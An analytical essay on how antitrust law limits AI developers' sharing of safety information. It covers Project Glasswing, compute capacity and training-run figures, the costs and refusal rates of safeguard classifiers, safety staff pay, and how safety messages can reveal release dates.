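### Does Project Glasswing shut out competitors?

A related problem arose in 2026, when Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. The model had found thousands of security flaws in widely used software. Anthropic instead gave access to more than 40 companies that maintain important digital infrastructure, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Cisco, the security firm CrowdStrike and the bank JPMorganChase. Under this arrangement, called Project Glasswing, the companies could use the model only to find and fix flaws, and would share information and good practices with one another.

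Singh, writing in the competition policy magazine ProMarket, warns that the project could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act. Google can use the model to secure its browser and CrowdStrike is also a member, but competing browser makers and smaller security firms are left out. When the model or one like it becomes widely available, the outsiders' products may be easier to attack, and customers may move to the members. Singh also finds it unclear how Anthropic chose the companies, since OpenAI, Meta and Oracle are missing.

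Singh's second objection is that forty powerful companies that exchange technical data and practices in private may start to behave alike in the market. Their practices could also become unofficial standards that newcomers struggle to meet. Singh notes that AI companies have exaggerated dangers before and that some critics regard the secrecy around Mythos as marketing.

The best reply to the first objection is that if Anthropic alone decided whom to supply, it made a choice businesses are usually free to make, and the members did not jointly refuse to deal with anyone. That defence would be weaker if members had a say in who could join. It also does not cover the information members share with each other, because they could decide together to withhold it from outsiders.

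Anthropic also had few better options. Releasing the model to everyone would have let attackers use it before anyone had fixed the flaws, and keeping it private would have left the flaws for somebody else to find. Many of the repairs help outsiders too, since a small company that runs Microsoft's software is safer once Microsoft has fixed it. Abbott, who does not discuss Glasswing, argues that security work of this general kind often benefits competition and that courts should judge it under the rule of reason. Abbott would not protect rules that exclude rivals without a technical or investment-based reason.

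This reply is weaker for a small browser maker, which gets no benefit from repairs to Google's browser. Anthropic could admit such companies before a general release, under the same restrictions on use. It could also publish its membership criteria, which would make it easier to judge whether it had excluded anyone for commercial reasons.

Many of the members do not compete with each other. A bank and a maker of network equipment, for example, have little to coordinate. Google, Microsoft and Amazon do compete, including in cloud computing. They can safely tell each other how to find and repair a flaw in software they all use. But if they also agreed that 30 days was soon enough to repair it, they would no longer have to compete to protect their customers sooner.

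Singh proposes that the companies ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. The department could limit how long the exclusive access lasts, restrict the exchange to security risks and check that members do not use the model to improve their commercial products. It issued several such letters quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic, when medical suppliers wanted to cooperate on protective equipment and medicines. A letter would make a government lawsuit much less likely but would not rule one out.

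## Is compute data capacity information?

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train models and answer customers' requests. A developer that runs short of it has to turn customers away or limit their use, even if those customers prefer its models. Compute therefore limits a developer's sales much as the size of a factory limits a manufacturer's. The European Commission lists capacity as a sensitive subject alongside prices and costs.

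### Why do competitors want to know each other's capacity?

A firm with spare capacity can take customers from a competitor that raises its price. Suppose a developer answers 800 million requests a day and is considering charging 10% more. Customers who send 150 million of those requests would rather switch to its only competitor. If the competitor has room for all of them, the developer keeps 650 million requests at the higher price, and its revenue falls by about 11%. If the competitor has room for only 20 million, most of those customers have to stay, and revenue rises by about 7%. The developer's decision therefore depends on its competitor's spare capacity, which it normally has to guess.

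Knowing a competitor's capacity plans can also discourage a company from expanding. In 2009, the chief executive of Sanderson Farms, a chicken processor, told investors that it made no sense for the company to "ramp up" production, because Agri Stats data showed that no competitor was going to. The complaint in the Federal Register cites this as an example of processors using shared data to hold back output.

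An American case about television advertising dealt with capacity more directly. A station has a limited number of advertising slots and can't sell one after the programme has aired. In November 2018, the Justice Department sued Sinclair Broadcast Group and five other station owners for exchanging "pacing" data, and settled with them the same day. The Justice Department's *United States v. Sinclair Broadcast Group, Inc., et al* (2018) explains that pacing compares the revenue a station has booked for a period with what it had booked at the same point a year earlier. If a station's June bookings are 25% ahead of last year's, it probably has few June slots left and little reason to offer discounts.

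Firms that sold advertising for competing stations exchanged these figures at least once a quarter and passed them to the station owners. Some of these firms represented several stations in the same area and had promised to keep their sales teams separate, but the teams shared the figures anyway. In some areas, station employees exchanged them directly. This information reached managers who set prices. According to the complaint, the figures helped stations predict one another's prices and resist advertisers who tried to play them off against each other.

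The settlement barred the six companies for seven years from sharing non-public advertising sales data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sinclair and 5 other media firms settle Justice Department claims* (2018). The ban covered information less than 18 months old about prices, pacing, revenue, market shares and "holding capacity". The companies paid no fines, and Raycom, one of the six, told Courthouse News that it had seen no evidence of an effect on competition. The Justice Department later settled with five more broadcasters. Because the companies settled, no court decided whether the exchanges were illegal.

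The Justice Department excluded market-wide figures and measurements of a station's past holding capacity from the ban. The second exception would suit AI less well, because a chip that a developer installed last March is probably still running, whereas last March's advertising slots are gone. Past capacity is therefore a much better guide to next month's supply for a developer than for a station.

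### What counts as capacity in AI?

The number of chips a developer owns or rents is the nearest equivalent to the size of a factory, and chips on order show how much that capacity will grow. But a competitor that wants to predict prices also needs to know how many of the developer's chips are available to serve customers.

Developers use the same chips for two main purposes: research and training, and serving customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about equally between the two in 2025. Changing this split can increase supply without new chips. If a developer cuts the share for research and training from 60% to 30%, the share for customers rises from 40% to 70%, so it can serve 75% more requests.

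"Utilisation" can mean the proportion of a developer's chips that are busy, from which a competitor can tell whether the developer has room for more customers. Engineers also use the word for the proportion of a chip's theoretical top speed that a program achieves. This second figure reflects the engineers' skill and may be a trade secret, but it doesn't measure spare capacity, because a developer whose chips all run at 40% of top speed may still have no chips free.

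Chip counts predict sales less exactly than advertising slots do, because a developer can answer more requests with the same chips by switching customers to a smaller model, and can sometimes rent more chips. Renting is harder when chips are scarce, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the supply of computing power.

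Some developers rent chips from competitors. Anthropic, for example, rents from Google and from SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI. These suppliers necessarily know how many chips they provide, and they can use that knowledge to schedule deliveries. But scheduling deliveries gives them no reason to share it with the people who set prices for Google's Gemini or SpaceXAI's Grok.

Developers regard one another's capacity as commercially important. In April 2026, OpenAI sent its investors a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". According to Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, OpenAI estimated in the memo that Anthropic would have 3 to 4 gigawatts of computing capacity by the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 a year later. (Developers often measure data centres by the electricity they can draw.) Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI described Anthropic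 as short of compute while both companies were preparing to go public. If Anthropic had privately supplied those forecasts, OpenAI would have known how much new supply to expect from its competitor and when.

### Why do safety discussions involve compute?

Lawmakers use training compute to decide which models need extra safety rules, because it is easier to measure than danger and models trained with more of it are usually more capable. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the EU's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the developer can contest this. California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (Orrick, 2025) notes that this total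 includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run.

Safety and legal teams may want to compare how they count training compute. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the AI Act, the total includes compute used to generate private training data, even data the developer later throws away. It excludes compute used for safety tests and failed experiments that improve the model only by teaching the engineers something. Developers can discuss such rules using an invented training run. If they use their own runs as examples, they may disclose the size of a future model.

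Safety commitments can also include compute figures. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to research on controlling AI much smarter than people. A percentage alone reveals little about capacity. But if a developer has promised a fifth of its chips to safety and one of its researchers mentions that the safety team has 40,000, anyone can work out that the developer has 200,000 in total.

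Developers would need the most detailed figures if they had to check that a competitor had slowed down. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, reports that Amodei wants outside evaluators and an antitrust waiver for coordination on safety. Whether or not an agreement to slow down is legal, checking compliance would require data on the size and dates of training runs. Even that might not be enough. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, not final training runs, so a developer could keep its big runs within the limit and still speed up its research. To rule that out, the checker would need records of almost everything the developer's chips were doing, which would include most of what a competitor would like to know about the developer's capacity.

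### Working out when a training run will finish

The European Commission gives a simple formula for estimating training compute from hardware:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

Here *C* is the total number of operations, *N* the number of chips, *L* the length of the run in seconds, *H* each chip's top speed in operations per second, and *U* the proportion of that speed the developer achieves. Anyone who knows four of these quantities can calculate the fifth.

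Suppose a developer tells its competitors that it began a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations on 1 March, using 100,000 chips. The competitors know the type of chip, which can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and assume the developer achieves 40% of that rate. Together the chips perform 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. The run will therefore take 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days, and finish around 24 July.

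The competitors can be fairly sure that the developer won't launch the finished model before then. They also learn that 100,000 chips will be free in late July unless the developer immediately starts another run. Until then, the developer may have little room for new customers, so a competitor can keep its prices high through the spring. In August, the developer might cut prices to fill the idle chips, and a competitor that expects this could sign its largest customers to annual contracts in July.

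The finish date depends on the assumptions behind it. If the developer achieves 50% of top speed instead of 40%, the run takes 116 days and ends in late June. At 30%, it takes 193 days and ends in September. The developer could also add chips halfway through or lose weeks to breakdowns. The figure for total compute may be uncertain too. The European Commission accepts estimates within 30%, and an error of up to that size would put the finish between 10 June and 5 September. A competitor can narrow the range considerably if it also learns that the run was half finished in mid-May.

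Training compute can also help reveal a model's size. For some language models, total compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts) multiplied by the number of tokens in the training data. If competitors know that a developer trained on 50 trillion tokens, they can estimate that a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations produces a model with about 1.7 trillion parameters. That gives them some idea of how many chips the developer will need to serve customers. The formula doesn't work well for models that use only some of their parameters for each token.

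### How much can outsiders already estimate?

Competitors can learn roughly how much compute a developer has from public estimates, without a private exchange. Epoch AI published estimates for five developers in September 2026, expressed as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. The last column below divides the upper end of each range by the lower end.

| Developer | Best estimate, December 2025 | 90% range | Upper end ÷ lower end |
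|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 2.7 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 1.3 |

The OpenAI estimate starts from the company's statement that it used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the researchers converted this into a number of chips, using Nvidia's sales and the power each type of chip needs. They got a similar number, 1.64 million, from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing.

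Anthropic's capacity is harder to estimate. Epoch AI relied mainly on the 1.4-gigawatt figure in OpenAI's memo, and allowed a wider margin of error because OpenAI might be biased. By that measure, Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Yet it reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025, perhaps because it rented cheaper chips or added most of its capacity late in the year. For Google and Meta, the main difficulty is that outsiders can't see how the parent company divides its chips between its leading AI models, its other products and its cloud customers.

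A developer that privately confirmed the estimate of its compute would therefore still tell competitors something. Google DeepMind might have had anywhere from about 40% less compute than the best estimate for OpenAI to almost 50% more. SpaceXAI would reveal much less by confirming its total, because outsiders already know it to within about 15%.

These estimates are also old by industry standards. They appeared about nine months after the date they describe, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. At that rate, it would have nearly tripled in those nine months.

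Outsiders know least about how a developer is using its chips now. Financial reports may show how it divided its compute last year, but not how many chips it will free for customers next month or when its current training run began. Its total compute at the end of last year is therefore among the safer figures to mention, at least where good public estimates exist, while its plans for using that compute over the next few months are among the most sensitive information.

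### Can developers share compute figures more safely?

A developer can choose to disclose only whether a model is above or below a set amount of compute, and how much this reveals depends on where the threshold lies. The largest training run known to Epoch AI by the middle of 2026, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 50 times the EU threshold and five times California's. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold within months. Competitors learn nothing when a leading developer says its next model will exceed the EU threshold. They may learn a lot when a small company says this for the first time, because that company may be about to enter their market.

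A threshold close to the largest current runs would be more useful for safety but also more revealing to competitors. If a developer's last model took 5 × 10²⁶ operations and the developer says its next will take more than 10²⁷, competitors know that it is at least doubling its training compute.

Giving a range instead of an exact figure protects some compute data better than others. If a developer says that safety research gets between 10% and 20% of its research compute, competitors would learn little about how many customers it could serve, even if they combined the range with public estimates of the total. Ranges give much less protection to the proportion of chips in use. A developer that says it is using "more than 90%" of its chips reveals that it has little room for competitors' customers, and knowing whether the exact figure is 93% or 97% would add little.

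**Industry totals.** The European Commission accepts that publishing an industry's total capacity can help both competitors and customers. But public estimates make it easier to work out the individual figures behind a total. Suppose an association published the combined compute of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI for December 2025. OpenAI could subtract its own figure and the public range for SpaceXAI, which spans 149,000 chips. That would probably narrow Google DeepMind's compute to a range of the same width, less than a tenth as wide as the public range.

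Developers can give exact compute figures to a regulator, which does not compete with them. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold or learning that a model will reach it, so the notice may arrive before training ends. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million.

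The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, part of the voluntary Code of Practice, shows how developers can prepare the same facts at different levels of detail. The Commission's AI Office and national authorities can see the figures meant for them only if the AI Office requests those figures.

| Fact | AI Office | National authorities | Companies that build on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
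| Training compute | At least two significant figures | Nearest power of ten | Nothing |
| Training time | Number of days, and chips multiplied by days | One of four ranges, such as 3–6 months | Nothing |
| Number of parameters | At least two significant figures | One of eight ranges | The same range |
| Energy used for training | At least two significant figures | At least two significant figures | Nothing |

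For the 145-day run described earlier, a national authority would see about 10²⁶ operations and a training time of three to six months. If it interpreted the operation count as anything from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷, and assumed the same chips running at 40% of top speed, it could conclude only that the developer used between about 16,000 and 320,000 chips.

The energy figure undoes much of this protection. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 draws about 1.45 kilowatts, including its share of the surrounding equipment. At that rate the run would use about 510,000 megawatt-hours, from which an official could estimate a total of roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The official could then use the range for training time to narrow the number of chips to between about 80,000 and 160,000. This does little harm when the official has a duty of confidentiality, but developers that copied the form for exchanges with competitors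 would have to round the energy figure too.

An authority could also check a developer's records against a compute limit and tell others only whether the developer had kept to it. Where no authority can do this, developers could appoint what the European Commission calls a trustee, an independent outsider who receives the detailed data and passes on only what the others need. The trustee would have to understand training records well enough to notice when a developer had split one run into several smaller ones. It would also have to keep information about idle chips confidential.

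## Do safety budgets, staffing and safeguard costs count as cost information?

A developer's capacity limits how many customers it can serve, and its costs limit how low it can set its prices. Cost data are sensitive because a firm that knows a competitor's costs can estimate how far the competitor will cut its prices and whether the competitor can match another firm's cut.

Suppose two developers are bidding to supply a bank. Answering the bank's requests costs the first developer $2.00 per million tokens and the second $2.48. If the first developer knows nothing about the second's costs, it might bid $2.10 to avoid being underbid. If it knows them, it can bid $2.45, because the second developer would lose money by matching that price. The bank then pays 35 cents more per million tokens, or $35,000 more a month if it uses 100 billion tokens, even though the developers have not agreed on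 anything.

The second developer might still bid $2.30 and accept a loss to win a well-known customer. A company with patient investors can do this for some time, so its costs give competitors only a rough idea of its lowest price.

### Which safety costs affect prices?

Pricing depends most on the cost of answering one more request. Classifiers add to that cost because the developer has to run them on every token a customer sends, whereas a safety team's salaries stay the same when the customer sends more.

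| Figure | Link to the price of an answer | What a competitor could learn | What another safety team could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total safety budget | Weak, since most of it is fixed | How much the developer invests in safety; a sudden rise may point to a new product | A rough comparison of effort |
| Safety headcount and hiring plans | Weak | Which subjects the developer will work on next | How many people a task needs |
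| Pay | Weak | What it would take to hire or keep a researcher | Nothing |
| Percentage a safeguard adds to computing cost | Moderate | How efficient the safeguard is | Whether it could afford the same method |
| Dollars a safeguard adds per million tokens | Strong | Part of the cost of each answer | Little more than the percentage tells it |

Figures that are weakly linked to price can reveal more when combined. For example, a developer that discloses both its safety payroll and its safety headcount also discloses the average pay of its safety staff.

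A Senate bill that would exempt some exchanges of AI safety information does not permit "exchanges of price or cost information", according to the text from Sen. Adam Schiff's office. The bill does not define cost information, so a court might treat a safety team's annual budget the same way as the cost of producing an answer.

### How much does a safeguard add to the cost of an answer?

Anthropic has published computing costs and refusal rates for two generations of its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous content, such as help with chemical or biological weapons. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first generation added 23.7% to the computing cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the successor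 would add roughly 1% to the computing cost if applied to Claude Opus 4's traffic, and that it refuses 0.05% of harmless queries.

Most of the saving came from using the expensive classifier less. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a detector that first checks every exchange. It needs very little computation because it uses calculations the model has already made, and it passes only about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. They estimate that the new system costs 3.5% as much to run as the previous generation. Since 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%, their estimate fits Anthropic's figure of roughly 1%.

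The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older design, it refused only 0.073% of real traffic, which would make the drop about a third. A developer can lower the refusal rate of either system by making it less strict, so the rate is not very informative without a measure of how many attacks get through.

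If a model costs $2 per million tokens to run, a safeguard with 24% overhead raises the developer's cost to $2.48, and one with 1% overhead raises it to $2.02.

A competitor that knows only the percentage learns little about price. If it thinks the model costs between $1 and $4 to run and learns that the overhead is 24%, it can work out only that the full cost is between $1.24 and $4.96. If it also learns that the base cost is $2, it knows that the developer loses money at any price below $2.48.

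The competitor can also do this calculation in reverse. If a developer has published an overhead of 24% and one of its engineers privately mentions that screening costs $0.48 per million tokens, the competitor can divide that by 24% to get the base cost of $2 per million tokens. Publishing the percentage therefore makes the dollar figure more sensitive.

A competitor can use a safeguard's percentage cost on two models to work out their relative running costs, even without a dollar figure. Suppose the same classifier adds 1% to the cost of running a developer's largest model and 5% to the cost of running a smaller one. If screening a million tokens costs the same for either model, the larger model must cost five times as much to run. A competitor that has estimated the cost of one can then estimate the other.

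Advance notice of a cheaper safeguard is more sensitive than a report on one already in use. In this example, replacing the first safeguard with the second cuts the total cost by 18.5%. A competitor that hears about the change three months early knows the developer will soon be able to afford a lower price.

Developers can explain how to make safeguards cheaper without disclosing any of this. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a paper offered as a case study for other frontier developers, Google DeepMind researchers Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) estimate that checking every conversation with a second model of similar ability could double the cost of serving customers. Their combination of a cheap detector and a language model made slightly fewer errors than the language model alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The paper gives only relative costs, so readers can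 judge whether the method is worth copying without learning what Google pays to run Gemini.

### Refusals, speed and test scores

Safeguards can also make a product worse, and customers may mind that more than a slightly higher price. If a business sends ten million harmless requests a day, 38,000 would be wrongly refused at a refusal rate of 0.38%, but 5,000 at 0.05%. Each refusal may interrupt an automated process that a person then has to restart.

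An average refusal rate doesn't show the large differences between customers. Kramár and colleagues note that requests for help with cyberattacks closely resemble common requests from people defending their own systems. A security company is therefore likely to run into more wrong refusals than a travel agency. If a developer privately tells competitors that its new safeguard blocks 3% of harmless requests from security companies, the competitors' sales teams know to target those companies. A competitor's safety team needs to know which kinds of harmless request the safeguard wrongly blocks, but it can learn that from examples that contain no customer data.

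Delays from safeguards matter most to customers who need an immediate answer. A half-second delay on each reply might be unacceptable to a company that uses a model to handle phone calls, but barely noticeable to someone who has asked for a long report. Safeguards can also lower test scores. If a classifier blocks four questions in a 200-question biology test that the model would have answered correctly, the score falls by two percentage points.

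Once a model is on sale, customers can measure its speed and notice its refusals. Before the launch, figures on speed and refusals show competitors where the product will be weak. A developer also has less reason to speed up its next model if it learns that its competitors' next models will be just as slow.

### Safety staff and the labour market

Safety researchers' pay has little effect on the price of a model's answers, but it is itself the price of their labour, and US antitrust law protects competition among employers as well as sellers. If a developer is willing to pay a researcher $900,000 a year but learns that the only other bidder will stop at $700,000, it can offer $720,000 instead, and the researcher loses $180,000 a year.

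Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* gives rough estimates of AI researchers' pay, from about $50,000 a year for postdoctoral researchers to more than $30 million for a few stars. A team's average pay can reveal information about a member at the top of this range. If a star who earns $30 million leaves a team of 50 whose other members earn $600,000 each, the average falls from about $1.19 million to $600,000.

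The main American guidance, the DOJ and FTC's *Antitrust Guidelines for Business Activities Affecting Workers* (2025), warns that exchanging competitively sensitive information about pay or other terms of employment may be unlawful if it harms or is likely to harm competition, even if the employers intended no harm. This also applies when employers exchange the information through a consultant or an algorithm. In one of its examples, poultry processors settled allegations that they had exchanged information about current and future wages both directly and through a data company.

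Employers can compete for workers without selling the same products. The guidelines give the example of aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers, which may hire the same engineers. METR doesn't sell AI models, but it may want to hire the same researchers as Anthropic or OpenAI. A meeting at which METR and several developers discussed salaries would therefore carry some of the same risk as a meeting of developers alone.

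The guidelines are not legally binding, and their political support is uncertain. The FTC approved them by three votes to two, days before the change of administration in January 2025. The law firm WSGR reports that the agencies had not formally withdrawn them a year later, but it advises companies to pay more attention to what the current enforcers do. These enforcers have continued to bring labour cases. In April 2025, the Justice Department won its first jury conviction for fixing wages, against a former executive of a home nursing agency. He had also hidden the investigation when he sold the company, and was sentenced to 40 months in prison.

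A British case is closer to an ordinary exchange between personnel departments. WSGR reports that in March 2025 the CMA fined sports broadcasters a total of £4.2 million for colluding over freelance pay. The broadcasters had compared the daily rates they offered, partly to "avoid getting into a bidding war".

American employers used to have clearer rules for pay surveys. Morgan Lewis' *DOJ and FTC Issue Antitrust Employment Law Guidelines* (2025) explains that guidance from 2016 allowed surveys that met safe-harbour conditions, which the agencies withdrew in 2023. A developer can look up the going rate in job advertisements, since California requires most employers to include a salary range. The range leaves out company shares, which can be a large part of a researcher's pay.

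Managers at competing developers might be tempted to agree not to recruit each other's safety staff, because losing key people could force a team to postpone a safety test. The Justice Department can prosecute such agreements as crimes. In 2010, it sued Adobe, Apple, Google and three other technology companies over promises not to cold-call each other's employees, and all six settled. The 2025 guidelines say that such a promise restricts competition even if the companies remain free to hire anyone who applies.

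Hiring plans can also reveal product plans. A developer about to recruit 30 people to test the safety of household robots probably intends to sell software for those robots. Safety teams can discuss what skills a job requires, how to train people for it and how many reviewers they need for a thousand suspicious cases, without saying whom they will hire next or what they will pay.

### What do developers publish about their spending?

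OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day. That would be $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. The figure covers more than safety researchers, but it gives other developers some idea of how much AI a research team might use.

OpenAI valued this use at the list prices an outside customer would have paid, so the figure does not show what the computing cost OpenAI. If an employee privately added that the real cost was $800 a day, competitors could infer that OpenAI's costs are about a third of its list prices for that mix of models, and then estimate how far OpenAI could cut those prices before losing money.

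A series of figures over time reveals more than a single figure. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* found that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently doubled about once a month. At that rate, $2,400 a day would become more than $150,000 in six months, which is hardly plausible, so the trend is a poor basis for a forecast. But it suggests that OpenAI's staff are using a growing amount of computing power that the company might otherwise sell to customers.

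Safety teams at other companies can discuss these published figures, but they should be more careful about sharing their own in return. If four developers told each other every month how much AI their researchers used, they could see whose research was speeding up long before any of them published a result.

### Would a benchmark raise safety spending?

Developers could ask an outside organisation to collect their safety spending figures and publish a benchmark. Managers who want a larger safety budget could then show their board what others spend. The organisation would have to hide individual figures, which is hard when only a few firms take part. Even a median offers little protection in a small group, since the median of five figures is one firm's exact figure. A benchmark based on one annual figure from each of a dozen or more developers would be safer, especially if it showed safety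 spending as a share of research spending. Using shares would hide the size of each budget and stop the largest company from dominating the result.

The developers would also need to agree on what counts as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful, so a company that wanted to look responsible could include all of that training, while another might include none.

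Spending may be a poor measure of safety, because a benchmark based on it would record a cut when a safeguard becomes both cheaper and more effective. The new generation of Constitutional Classifiers costs about 96% less to run than the previous one. Paid attackers also found serious weaknesses in it at about a quarter of the previous rate, although the new rate rests on a single discovery.

A benchmark's effect on safety spending would depend on which developers respond to it. Suppose five developers spend 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10% of their research budgets on safety, an average of 6%. If the two lowest spenders raise their share to 6%, the average rises to 7.2%. If the two highest spenders cut theirs to 6%, it falls to 4.8%.

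Commercial pressure makes developers more likely to respond to a spending benchmark by cutting safety spending than by raising it. In the Agri Stats case, the government's economist found that chicken processors responded more readily to comparisons when the response would raise their prices. A finance director who learns that the company spends 10% on safety while the average is 6% has an obvious reason to suggest a cut. If only the developers can see the benchmark, outsiders can't use it to press the lowest spenders to spend more.

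Publishing the benchmark would help only a little, because the data would be anonymous and customers and regulators could not tell which companies spent less than average. Each developer could instead decide on its own to publish its safety spending as a share of research spending and explain what it counts. Outsiders could then identify the low spenders but would learn very little about the price of an answer.

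Developers that want to rule out cuts might promise each other to spend at least 5% on safety. Each could still spend more, but they would be jointly deciding their costs, which goes further than sharing information. If they also agreed to add a safety surcharge to customers' bills to pay for it, they would be fixing part of the price.

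## When does safety information disclose a release date?

A competitor that knows a developer's costs can estimate how low the developer's prices could go. If it also knows the developer's release dates, it can tell when it will next face serious competition. Suppose the competitor has finished a new model and expects the developer to launch a similar one in the same month. It will probably set a low price to sign up customers first. If it learns that the developer needs another three months, it can charge more until then.

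Future product plans are among the most sensitive information because competitors can respond to them before customers hear of the product. Once a model is on sale, competitors can still cut prices or improve their own models, but customers already have another choice.

Release dates matter more in AI than in most industries because developers replace their models quickly. If a model leads the market for four months, a two-week delay takes away about 12% of that time. For a car that stays on sale for six years, the same delay takes away less than 1%. One commentary, *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier*, describes 90 days as longer than a product cycle.

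Customers may lose out when a better model arrives late. In September 2026, a group of subscribers sued four developers over an alleged agreement to slow down, claiming that it would reduce the value of their subscriptions (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

Sharing a release date can also make AI less safe. A developer that learns that a competitor will launch on the 20th might cut its own safety tests short to launch on the 18th.

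### Which safety messages give away timing?

A message can reveal when a model will go on sale without mentioning a launch date.

| Message | What a competitor can infer | Safer wording |
|---|---|---|
| "We began the final biology tests on Monday" | The model is nearly finished and may launch within weeks | "This test takes about three weeks and needs two virologists" |
| "Government testers got the model on 3 August" | Roughly when the first customers will get it | "Government testers know how to run this test" |
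| "We need a fix for this jailbreak by the 20th" | The launch is probably soon after the 20th, and the new model is still vulnerable | "This jailbreak works on models already on sale, so please treat it as urgent" |
| "We have postponed our launch because the model can help a novice culture a virus" | The competitor has more time before it faces the new model | "Current methods can produce a model that helps a novice culture a virus, so test for this before release" |

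Other safety teams need to know how long a test takes so that they can plan their own, but not when the developer started it. The start date is especially revealing if competitors know how long the developer usually takes to get from final testing to launch. Suppose its last three models went on sale 31, 35 and 38 days after final testing began. A competitor that learns final testing of the next model began on 1 September will expect a launch between 2 and 9 October.

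The sender can more safely explain the urgency of a jailbreak warning by citing the danger to current users. If the jailbreak works only on the sender's unreleased model, other developers have no reason to hurry, so the sender can leave out the deadline.

Rewording a message to leave out a postponed launch can weaken the warning, because other developers may take a danger more seriously if they know that a competitor gave up sales because of it. The sender can convey some of that seriousness by describing what the model did in the test, or it can announce the delay publicly.

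Arranging a meeting can also reveal a release date. If the head of a safety team tells a working group that nobody on her team is free until after the 14th, competitors may guess why. She can instead give only the dates that suit her.

Some people need to know when a model will be released, such as those who must fix software before attackers can use the model against it. Most of them work for companies that do not sell AI models, so a developer can tell them the date with less antitrust risk. Google and Microsoft do sell AI models, so their security staff should keep the date from colleagues who sell AI.

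### What does the 30-day government review reveal?

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created a new date that developers might accidentally disclose. It requires officials to design a voluntary arrangement for "covered frontier models", which are models with advanced abilities in cyberattack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other "trusted partners", who get it early partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

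Suppose a developer gives the government access to a model on 3 August and mentions this to a competitor. If the developer allows the full 30 days, the first partners will get the model on 2 September. The competitor can then use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to estimate the public release date. OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June but limited it to a small group at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the government had cleared a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. If the new model also waits 12 days between limited release and clearance, ordinary customers will be able to use it from about 14 September.

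If the developer released its last model on 1 June and usually releases one every three to four months, the competitor could expect the next at any time in September without knowing the submission date. With the date, it can plan a price cut or its own launch for the second week of September.

The calculation can be wrong. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that allows only ten could launch in mid-August. One earlier case is also weak evidence of how long the limited release will last. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that OpenAI promised broader availability only "in the coming weeks". The government can also interrupt sales after a launch. In June, Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline days after unveiling them, to comply with an order that barred foreign nationals from using the models.

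A longer review would give competitors earlier notice of a release. A draft of the order allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). A competitor that heard about a submission might have time to change its own product in 90 days. If the review took 14 days, the competitor could do little except adjust its prices or release something it had already finished, though it would have a better idea of the launch date.

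The order provides for confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements on the government's access. These should prevent officials from passing the submission date to competitors but may not stop the developer from doing so. A developer should also be careful about telling competitors that the government has classified its next model as a covered frontier model. That would reveal that the model is strong at cybersecurity and that the developer has begun the process leading to release.

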